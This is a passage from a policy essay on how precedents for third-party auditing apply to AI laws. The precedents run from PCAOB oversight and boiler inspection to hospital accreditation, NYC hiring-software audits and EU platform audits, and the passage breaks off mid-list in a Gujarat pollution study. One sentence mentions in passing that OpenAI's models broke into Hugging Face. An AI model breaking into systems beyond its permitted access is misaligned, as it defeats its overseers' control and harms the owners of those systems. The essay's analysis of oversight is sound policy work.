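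The act also extended auditing from the accounts to the routines that produce them. Managers must assess their own internal controls, such as the rule that one employee can't both approve a payment and send it. At larger companies, the auditor must give a separate opinion on whether those controls work. This review of controls is the part of financial auditing closest to the "detailed assessment" of internal controls in Illinois's AI law, but it gives an incomplete warning of fraud. The New York Times (2017) described a study in which auditors had reported serious weaknesses at only about 30% of the companies that later disclosed accounting problems.

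Congress finally answered Barkley's question by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that registers auditors, writes standards for them, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget, and compulsory fees from companies and brokers fund it. Logothetis (2026), in *Chairman Logothetis Statement on the PCAOB’s Draft Strategic Goals and Objectives*, blames the scandals on the lack of independent oversight and notes that the American stock market shrank from about $18 trillion to $11 trillion as confidence fell. The collapse of the dot-com boom caused much of that loss, so the drop is a poor measure of what bad auditing cost.

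Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The body Demis Hassabis has proposed would instead mainly test AI models. Illinois has neither kind of body, and its law requires private audits but provides for almost no inspection of the auditors, much like the arrangement Congress chose in 1933 and abandoned in 2002.

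### Whether inspecting auditors improved audits

The effect of PCAOB inspections is difficult to measure because they began alongside many other reforms. To isolate it, the accounting researchers Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett used differences in when the new oversight reached particular auditors and their clients. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprises in companies' reported earnings after oversight began, as would be expected if investors trusted the accounts more. This is good evidence that inspection made accounts more credible to investors, but it isn't a direct measure of how many errors auditors caught.

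The board's reports come closer to measuring the quality of the work. Inspectors look for audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Such a finding doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because those audits look risky, so the results can't be applied to all audits.

The Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies worth about 80% of the American stock market. The share of their inspected audits with such a deficiency was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). It was 26% in both 2022 and 2023 and 20% in 2024. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that it then dropped to 8% in 2025. Inspectors found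 deficiencies in 34% of the audits they checked at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, the next two firms, though both had also improved.

The share of audits with serious gaps did not fall steadily over twenty years of inspection. Inspectors still found such gaps in about a quarter of the Big Four audits they checked in 2023, even though the profession has settled rules and a great deal of practice.

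The 2025 figures have raised a different doubt. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds that the Big Four's overall improvement was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. Its author suspects that the board or the SEC may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed. The evidence is circumstantial. The four reports carry dates up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all carried the same date, and the board published no explanation of the improvement. Federal law keeps draft reports and firms' objections secret, so the public can't tell whether the improvement came from better auditing or more lenient inspections.

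### The board's position in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have eliminated the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members and pressed it to cut staff and spending.

The board's 2026 budget was $362.1 million, 9.4% below the 2025 figure (PCAOB, *Statement in Support of the 2026 Budget*). In November it approved $350 million for 2027, still subject to the SEC's agreement (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Together the two cuts would bring the budget about 12% below its 2025 level.

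Enforcement has fallen much further. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 auditing cases completed in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. In August the board was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

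The board presents these changes as a shift in priorities. One member said in PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* that inspectors would focus more on firms' quality control systems and that enforcement staff would pursue violations that put investors at significant risk. That could be a sensible use of a smaller budget, but it could also mean that inspectors look at well-written procedures and fewer actual audits.

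The audit duty survived the change of government in Washington, but the SEC could still reshape the board's inspections of auditors through appointments and budgets, without a vote in Congress. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar risk for AI oversight by giving a single Under Secretary comparable influence over the organizations that assess AI developers. Legislators could reduce that risk by guaranteeing the overseer's funding and requiring it to publish both the findings its inspectors proposed and the ones it kept.

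### How far the comparison with AI holds

Financial auditors start with books that are designed to be checked. In double-entry bookkeeping, a company records every transaction in at least two accounts, and the totals must balance. Outsiders often hold matching records, so if a company claims to have $2 million in the bank, the auditor can ask the bank to confirm it.

AI developers have some records like these. A cloud provider's invoices can help confirm how much computing power a developer used, and dated logs can show whether staff ran a promised test before a release. But nobody outside the company holds a matching record of how dangerous a model is. The comparison with financial auditing therefore supports compliance audits much better than adequacy assessments.

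Financial auditors can also learn a lot from samples, because a business repeats the same kinds of transaction. An auditor who picks 300 invoices at random and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the invoices are wrong. Ruling out rarer failures takes much larger samples. To be equally confident that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, an auditor would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no dangerous advice.

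Automated tests could cover that many conversations if they could detect dangerous advice. But random samples provide little information about people who are trying to defeat a safeguard, because attackers don't send typical questions and may keep searching until they find one that works.

A common argument in accounting is that having many clients keeps an auditor independent, because a scandal from bending the rules for one client would drive away the others. Bourveau and colleagues found that companies tended to choose auditors with large and varied client lists even before the SEC existed. A market with about seven clients, the middle estimate for Illinois, offers much less of this protection. Even a long client list isn't enough by itself. Andersen audited more than 2,000 public companies and still failed at Enron. Changing who chooses and pays the auditor might help more. Researchers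 tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

Financial audits also had readers who stood to lose money if the accounts were false. Shares in companies that bought audits voluntarily were easier to trade, so managers who wanted to raise money had a reason to pay for audits. In Bourveau and colleagues' sample, the companies that never adopted audits were larger, more profitable and more likely to pay dividends. Some were exempt, but the pattern suggests that rich companies with less need to please new investors could more easily refuse audits.

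Investors in AI developers may come to want audits for the same reason, especially if an accident could destroy the value of their shares. But that pressure would be weakest on a developer that doesn't need to raise money.

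## What safety inspection shows about moving from voluntary to required checks

Safety inspection is in some ways a closer precedent than auditing company accounts, because the AI laws of 2026 aim mostly to prevent physical harm rather than to protect investors' money. In the United States, private bodies checked factory boilers, electrical goods and hospitals well before the law gave those checks much force. Legislators and regulators then used a different legal method in each case.

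### Steam boilers

Congress began requiring inspections of steamboat boilers in 1838, but there were far more boilers on land. *Boiler Explosions*, an 1869 article in Scientific American, said that most states probably had some provision for inspecting those too, but that it was so inefficient "as almost to amount to nothing".

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, already offered a private alternative by inspecting the boilers it insured. According to Munich Re, which now owns the company, the founders expected inspections to make boilers safer and insurance to give owners a reason to accept being inspected. The company also stood to lose money if its inspectors missed a dangerous fault.

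Owners could avoid inspection by going without the insurance, and explosions remained common. The company recorded 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. In 1888 the company wrote its own boiler standards, and the manufacturers' association adopted them a year later. Supporters of a voluntary market for AI audits hope for much the same sequence.

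On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the building collapsed and caught fire, killing 58 people and injuring 117. According to the insurer's account, reprinted in *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010), the boiler had been under inspection since 1891, and an inspector had declared it perfectly safe less than three months before it exploded.

The probable cause was a crack hidden where two plates overlapped. At the inquest, state and insurance company inspectors agreed that no known test could find such a crack. The insurers had an interest in that conclusion, but the district attorney accepted it and held whoever had devised this type of boiler morally responsible.

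After another shoe-factory explosion, in Lynn in December 1906, Massachusetts turned to regulating boiler design. A five-member board drafted a short set of rules, which the legislature endorsed, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The rules limited steam pressure and covered parts such as rivets and safety plugs. Regulating design was a sensible response to the Brockton explosion, because another inspection there would probably have found nothing. It helped that manufacturers already knew how to join plates edge to edge instead of overlapping them. AI developers have no equally obvious substitute for a model whose faults auditors can't find.

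Other states followed with their own laws. Ohio passed its law after a 1910 explosion at a Canton tinplate works killed between 15 and 17 people, according to Farm Collector. Companies that sold boilers across the country then had to meet many different standards. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes an industry official who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps on it.

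ASME completed a model boiler code in 1914. Some manufacturers opposed its limits on pressure, and several railway managers wanted different inspection rules. State legislatures gradually wrote the code into law. In 1919 state officials formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors so that states could accept each other's stamps and inspectors. Many states also let insurers' inspectors who held a state commission carry out the legally required inspections.

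Manufacturers therefore avoided many of the differences among state laws without an act of Congress. States could make their AI audit requirements similarly consistent by adopting a common standard, but someone would have to write one first.

Boilers became much safer. The 259 deaths in 1880 occurred in a country of about 50 million people. By the 1990s, boilers and other pressure vessels were killing roughly a dozen people a year in a population more than five times as large. Explosions are harder to compare because the later counts are of "incidents", which could include minor failures that hurt nobody. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors recorded 2,612 incidents in North America in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996.

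The law was only partly responsible for making boilers safer. Steel replaced wrought iron, welded drums replaced riveted ones, and engineers learned to X-ray the welds. Factories also replaced steam engines with electric motors, so fewer people worked near a large boiler.

### Electrical goods

Fire insurers had a similar reason to test electrical goods, because they paid for the damage when bad wiring started a fire. In 1893 insurers in Chicago hired William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to examine the wiring at the World's Fair. The following year, with their backing, he started the testing bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Manufacturers could put UL's mark on products that passed its tests.

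Cities and states gave the Underwriters Laboratories (UL) mark legal weight through building rules. Many adopted the National Electrical Code, first published in 1897, and required electricians to install approved or "listed" equipment. Local inspectors commonly accepted UL's mark as proof that equipment met this requirement. An electrician who installed an unlisted product could fail an inspection, even though no general law required manufacturers to use UL.

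Federal rules came after Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath*, one early rule accepted electrical equipment certified by a nationally recognized laboratory "such as, but not limited to," UL and Factory Mutual, another testing body with insurance roots. The rules didn't define "nationally recognized", so MET, a small laboratory in Baltimore, had to prove that it was enough like UL to count. Other provisions named only UL and Factory Mutual, and OSHA later recorded rival laboratories' claims that they lost business as a result.

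In 1973, OSHA wrote a procedure for accrediting laboratories but never put it into effect. MET sued, and in a 1983 settlement OSHA agreed to keep working on a new rule. In December 1987, with the rule still unfinished, a judge gave the agency 120 days to complete it.

The resulting rule, *Safety Testing or Certification of Certain Workplace Equipment and Materials* (Federal Register, 1988), removed the two names from 23 provisions. Laboratories now had to apply for federal recognition and show that they were competent and independent of manufacturers and employers. UL received temporary recognition for five years and then had to apply for renewal (Federal Register, 1995).

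The 1988 rule changed who could test products, but it didn't require tests of any additional products. Its immediate cause was a lawsuit over competition, not a fire. Naming two trusted laboratories had let OSHA start quickly, but it also gave them a privileged position for more than 15 years. A legislature could create the same problem if it named METR in an AI statute because few other organizations were ready.

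### Hospitals

Surgeons started the accreditation of American hospitals. In 1918 the American College of Surgeons set five minimum requirements, such as having an organized medical staff. The College estimated that the share of hospitals meeting them rose from 20% to 90% by 1935, according to the National Health Policy Forum's *Hospital Oversight in Medicare*. In 1951 the College joined other associations of doctors and hospitals to form the body now called the Joint Commission.

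The commission had accredited about 60% of hospitals by 1965, when Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Medicare could pay only hospitals that met certain conditions, and it needed thousands of them quickly, so Congress treated accredited hospitals as meeting the conditions. This resembled a presumption of conformity, but it was stronger, because at first the government had no power to check accredited hospitals for itself. Congress also barred officials from setting higher health and safety standards than the commission's.

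A hospital that wanted Medicare's money needed an outside check, but accreditation stayed voluntary because the hospital could ask for a government inspection instead. Critics soon complained that the accrediting commission's standards were too low and its visits too rare. In 1972 Congress let officials set higher standards and send state inspectors to a sample of accredited hospitals.

Those check surveys are unusually good evidence about private inspectors, because a state team examines the same hospital within 60 days without knowing what the accreditor found. The table combines results from GAO's *Medicare* (2004) and the *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare.

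| Fiscal year | Hospitals checked | Hospitals where the state found serious faults | Hospitals where the accreditor had missed them | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | 500 | 157 | 123 | 78% |
| 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 | 88% |
| 2020 (until March) | 40 | 19 | 18 | 95% |

The first row covers only the Joint Commission, and the other rows also include its competitors. CMS stopped the surveys in March 2020 because of the pandemic and did none in fiscal year 2021.

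Just over half of the serious faults the Joint Commission missed in GAO's sample concerned the physical environment, which includes fire safety. At one hospital in Alabama, several exits lacked emergency lighting and nobody had done the required yearly inspection of the fire alarms, faults a state inspector can notice without advanced medical knowledge.

The Joint Commission replied that hospitals met 98% of the requirements that the states had checked. It also said that some faults could have appeared after its visit, although CMS had tried to exclude those. The state inspectors were also inconsistent. They found serious faults in more than 45% of the hospitals they checked in California, Illinois and Ohio, in fewer than 10% in Florida and New York, and in none in Louisiana. In an earlier report, GAO had called the states' inspections unreliable compared with the commission's. The exact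 percentages are therefore doubtful, but the pattern is harder to dismiss because it was still there in 2019.

CMS's usual measure made accreditors look better because it divided the number of hospitals with missed faults by the number of all hospitals checked, which gave 42% for 2019 instead of 88%. GAO warned that this measure could hide poor performance. If two out of 100 hospitals had serious faults and the accreditor missed both, its miss rate would be only 2%.

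Accreditors also have a financial reason to be lenient, because the hospitals pay them. In fiscal year 2021, the Joint Commission reported 913 Medicare accreditation surveys of general hospitals and only four denials. Some accreditors have also sold consulting services to the hospitals they accredit, and CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026) describes the conflict this can create. CMS (2026) added in a fact sheet that some accreditors had warned facilities of their visits, against CMS policy.

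From June 2027, new rules will require accreditors to arrive unannounced for inspections and bar them from conducting mock inspections for a client before its first accreditation or in the 12 months before a renewal (CMS press release, 2026). CMS will also now check accreditors by watching their inspectors at work (CMS memo, 2026).

Watching inspectors work may show why they miss things, and it spares hospitals a second inspection. However, inspectors are likely to take more care when a regulator is present, and CMS will lose its best measure of what they miss on an ordinary day. An agency that oversees AI auditors should keep some independent repeat audits, which the FRONTIER Act would allow.

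### PIP breast implants

The European Union has long used private assessors called notified bodies to check medical devices, and its AI Act uses them too. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, hired the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV approved PIP's quality system, but PIP filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants.

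TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, later told police that he had ordered employees to hide the truth from TÜV. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. TÜV's responsibility was much harder to settle. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against TÜV the same year, but in 2021 the Paris court of appeal found TÜV negligent.

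The EU has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to device manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples. Illinois's AI law resembles the older European rules in that it doesn't expressly provide for surprise visits or tests of the model. Without these checks, a dishonest developer could show its auditor excellent records for one model while customers used another.

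### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturers' employees to do some of the checks on its behalf. Boeing therefore employed many of the people who checked its 737 MAX for the government. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

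In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development and extended it to lower speeds, but key FAA officials did not know about the change.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

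In 2020 the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It found that Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew a pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator test but did not tell the agency. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

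Congress kept the system of delegation but required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and barred Boeing and other manufacturers from interfering with those employees' work. An outside AI auditor would be more independent than a Boeing employee. But the FAA also failed because it didn't know enough to challenge what Boeing told it, and it had far more technical staff than a state office that mostly receives redacted audit reports.

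### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Four advantages helped private boiler inspection become a legal requirement: failures were easy to measure, insurers bore some of the losses, the technology was fairly stable, and disasters prompted legislators to act. The other cases had only some of these advantages.

| | Boilers | Electrical goods | Hospitals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable failures | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Mainly the smaller ones |
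| Insurers who bore the loss | Yes | Yes, at first | No | Rarely |
| Stable technology | Fairly | New products, familiar hazards | Slow-changing requirements | No |
| Event behind the legal change | Factory explosions | A new federal agency, then a lawsuit | The launch of Medicare | Alarm about new models |

Boiler explosions were frequent enough for engineers to learn which boilers failed and why. The catastrophes covered by Illinois's AI law are much rarer. If audits cut each developer's yearly chance of causing one from 2% to 1%, seven developers would cause, on average, one catastrophe about every 14 years instead of every seven. Illinois would need many decades of records to be confident that audits had helped.

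Auditors can learn more quickly from smaller failures. Once audits start in Illinois, officials could check whether the auditor had noticed the weakness behind each incident a developer reports.

A bigger gap is the financial stake that insurers had in inspections. Hartford had to pay claims when its inspectors missed a fault, while the Joint Commission and TÜV collected fees from the organizations they checked and did not automatically pay for their mistakes. A few cases can't prove that this made the difference, and Hartford's inspector missed the crack at Brockton despite the incentive. Still, AI auditors would start out more like the Joint Commission, since many AI insurers are excluding risks and the FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes. Legislators could restore part of the incentive by making negligent auditors liable for a limited amount, such as five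 times their fee.

A frontier developer can release several models in one year, and each may have abilities that the previous one lacked. Boiler technology also changed, but slowly enough for a yearly inspection to make sense. UL has always had new products to test, but the main hazards are still fire and electric shock. Medicare's original conditions for hospitals lasted 20 years without significant change.

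Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit conclusion state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. A new release or a serious incident would also trigger a review. This could make up for some of the instability, but auditors would have to decide which changes matter. An engineer can usually tell that a toaster has a new heating element and what to retest, but a little extra training may change a model in ways nobody expected.

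Voluntary checks can become legally required without a disaster. Congress gave hospital accreditation legal force through Medicare without one, and both houses of the Illinois legislature had passed the AI audit requirement before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But Massachusetts legislators knew what had gone wrong in the Brockton boiler explosion, so they could support specific rules about how to build a boiler. Illinois legislators had no comparable accident to learn from, which may be one reason they left developers to choose their own danger thresholds.

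If a serious AI accident happens, legislators will probably want specific rules quickly. Massachusetts was able to draw on an insurance company's experience with thousands of boilers. Illinois's auditors could begin to build similar experience in 2028, but much of it will stay in private files unless the state asks for the full reports.

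## Whether legally required audits find what is wrong

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Neither law deals with catastrophic risk, but in both places companies choose and pay private auditors, as AI developers will in Illinois. Researchers and government inspectors have looked at how many companies had the audits, what the auditors reported and what officials did about it.

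### Hiring software in New York

Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to screen job applicants or choose people for promotion. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it picks 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the women's "impact ratio" is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no such limit, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the number.

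*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked whether employers were publishing audit reports and notices to applicants. In autumn 2023, 155 students looked up 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The rates were only slightly higher among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, where 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

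An employer with no audit on its website may still be complying with the law. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies entirely on the software's score, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules apply, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

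Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing document. Some are innocent, such as the employer not using such software or sending its notices by email. Others are not, such as having an audit and keeping it private. The researchers use the term "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell these cases apart. They could count the employers that complied, but they couldn't estimate how many broke the law.

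Some employers seem to have withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for a required audit and then declined to post it.

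An employer may have a sound financial reason not to publish its audit. Someone suing for discrimination can use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence, and a large discrimination case can be very expensive. The city's fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick et al., 2025) found only 44 published reports sixteen months after the law took effect.

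The city did little to find out what companies were hiding. Its consumer and worker protection agency waited for complaints. But in December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's information line had misrouted 75% of test calls about hiring software, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had also reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

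The agency hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations and plans to ask some companies to demonstrate their software.

Most of New York's problems therefore arose before or after the audit itself. Illinois should at least find it easier to tell who needs an audit, because there are probably only about seven large frontier developers and they must file disclosure statements with the state. New York could have made hidden audits much rarer by requiring auditors to send every report directly to the city, but it didn't, and Illinois has no similar requirement.

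### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU leaves companies less room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) lets the European Commission designate an online platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission publishes a list of those it designates. Article 37 requires the companies that run them to pay for a yearly audit. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties, which range from explaining why it removed a post to reducing "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

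Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of them, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller firm that specializes in assessing algorithms.

The DSA's independence rules resemble those in American AI laws but are somewhat stricter. An auditor can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) points out that many of the accounting firms nevertheless had existing business relationships with the platforms. She also doubts that they all had the expertise to judge how platforms moderate content.

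OpenAI will soon need one of these auditors, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list as a search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The first platforms had about 16 months between designation and the end of their first audit. On that schedule, ChatGPT's first audit would finish around the end of 2027, just before the Illinois duty begins. The auditor will check whether OpenAI complies with the DSA, not whether it keeps its promises about dangerous capabilities.

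### Bad overall verdicts, mostly good conclusions

An auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty. Under the audit rules reproduced on Eurlexa, "positive with comments" means that the platform complied but the auditor suggested improvements or commented on the benchmarks the platform had supplied. The table combines figures from KPMG (2026) and Compact's *From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG authors. KPMG audits some of the platforms.

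| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 18 | 19 |
| Positive overall, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
| No overall opinion | 0 | 2 |
| Single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes that Wikipedia was the exception in the first round. In the second round, the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. Temu and XNXX had published no audit by December 2025.

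Almost every platform failed overall because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. If an auditor reaches 40 conclusions and a platform has an independent 6% chance of failing each one, its chance of passing all 40 is about 8%. A regulator learns little from a verdict that nearly every platform receives, so the separate conclusions are more useful.

Those conclusions are some evidence that auditors will criticize the companies that pay them. Zornetta found that auditors had identified material inaccuracies in nearly every platform's transparency disclosures. KPMG lists other frequent problems in how platforms write their terms and conditions and handle reports of illegal content. An auditor can check these duties fairly easily, for example by comparing a published number with the database it came from.

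The drop in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% is harder to interpret, because platforms may have fixed their problems or auditors may have become more lenient. The group of platforms also changed between rounds. The percentages apparently exclude duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion, since they add up to 100 without them. A platform could therefore look better because its auditor had stopped judging the duties it was most likely to fail.

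### How auditors handled systemic risk

The DSA's rules on systemic risk resemble the new AI safety laws most closely. Platforms must identify the serious risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them, but nobody has settled how much reduction is enough. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked paperwork. They asked whether the platform had a documented process, had linked each risk to a countermeasure and had kept the right records, and most platforms passed.

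The auditors' advice was cautious too. A platform must do a new risk assessment before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when an assessment is needed. They did not name a feature that should have triggered one, which would have required them to decide what "critical" meant.

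DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also criticized auditors for being reluctant to interpret the law, especially the parts about systems that recommend posts and videos. Auditors often worked from benchmarks the platforms had defined, much as Illinois auditors will work from the developer's own framework.

The DSA requires "reasonable assurance", which means that the auditor must positively state that the platform complied. Limited assurance, a weaker form, would let the auditor say only that it had found nothing wrong. Zornetta found that auditors usually based their statements on the platform's own documents and data and on interviews with its staff. Few systematically compared a platform's transparency report with the decisions it had entered in the Commission's public database, though this would have been a good way to find contradictions.

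Auditors could also test what a platform does to its users. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which examined first-round audits of large social media platforms, proposes audits in which testers simulate users and record what the algorithm shows them. For example, an auditor could create accounts that behave like 14-year-olds and record which videos the platform shows them. AI auditors can run a similar test by questioning a model directly.

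### X changes its auditor

X was the only platform to receive negative conclusions on systemic risk in the first round. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X told FTI that a separate assessment of data risks existed, but didn't provide it.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations. It argued that the law was unclear and that the Commission, which was already investigating X, might disagree with the auditor. X hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round.

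BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to the European Contact Group, an industry body that advises auditors, in many cases, to give no conclusion on a duty the Commission is investigating. The group says this is because the Commission may have important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear being sued or disciplined if they contradict the Commission. Auditors withheld conclusions on systemic risk at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round, and BDO later did the same at X.

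Nobody has shown that X hired BDO for this reason, but X could have predicted what a member of the group would do. The Commission has let the practice continue, although the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts that the DSA allows it. An American regulator could face the same problem if auditors stopped giving opinions whenever an attorney general opened an investigation. Legislators could prevent this by requiring auditors to reach a conclusion from the evidence they have seen, and protecting them if other evidence later proves that conclusion wrong.

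FTI was tougher than its competitors, but it also missed a problem. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reported that FTI found X had complied with the duty to give researchers access to public data. The Commission had already reached the opposite conclusion in its preliminary charges, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, including the one on researchers' access. FTI had relied on a review of X's internal processes. Calling a few researchers who had asked for data might have raised doubts.

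### Whether the Commission used the audits

Albert explains that the Commission bases its fines on its own findings and that audits can only provide background. However, Scott (2025) reports in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that the Commission and national regulators spent a year studying the audits and the platforms' own risk assessments to identify the most common risks.

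It is hard to find a fine that began with an audit. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission has fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. Yet AliExpress's first auditor had given no conclusion on how the company managed systemic risks.

Companies were still publishing the third round of reports on 1 December 2026. In one of them, FTI found for the second year in a row that Pornhub was failing to protect minors. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument, but after two audits it had not persuaded the company. Pornhub did keep its auditor despite the criticism, which suggests that X's response isn't inevitable.

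The Commission can still act on such findings, but it already had investigators and the power to demand evidence, so it didn't need auditors to tell it where to look. A small state office with neither might depend on auditors much more, so it would do more damage if they withheld a conclusion or got it wrong.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

X could replace its auditor because X was the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a company loses that power. The study took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required yearly audits of many heavily polluting factories since 1996.

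Factories hired and paid the auditors, who were supposed to measure pollution three times a year and report to the state pollution board. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed a certificate and could lose it for cheating. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. A factory that failed to file an audit risked losing its water and electricity.

But auditors and factory managers told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Doing the work properly cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory, while factories in the study that kept the old system paid about 24,000 on average, so some auditors were probably inventing their measurements.

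The researchers studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat during the audit years 2009 and 2010. By random selection, 240 factories stayed under the old system and 233 moved to a new one, which differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and factories had to use the auditor they got.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund. At 45,000 rupees, it covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
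3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
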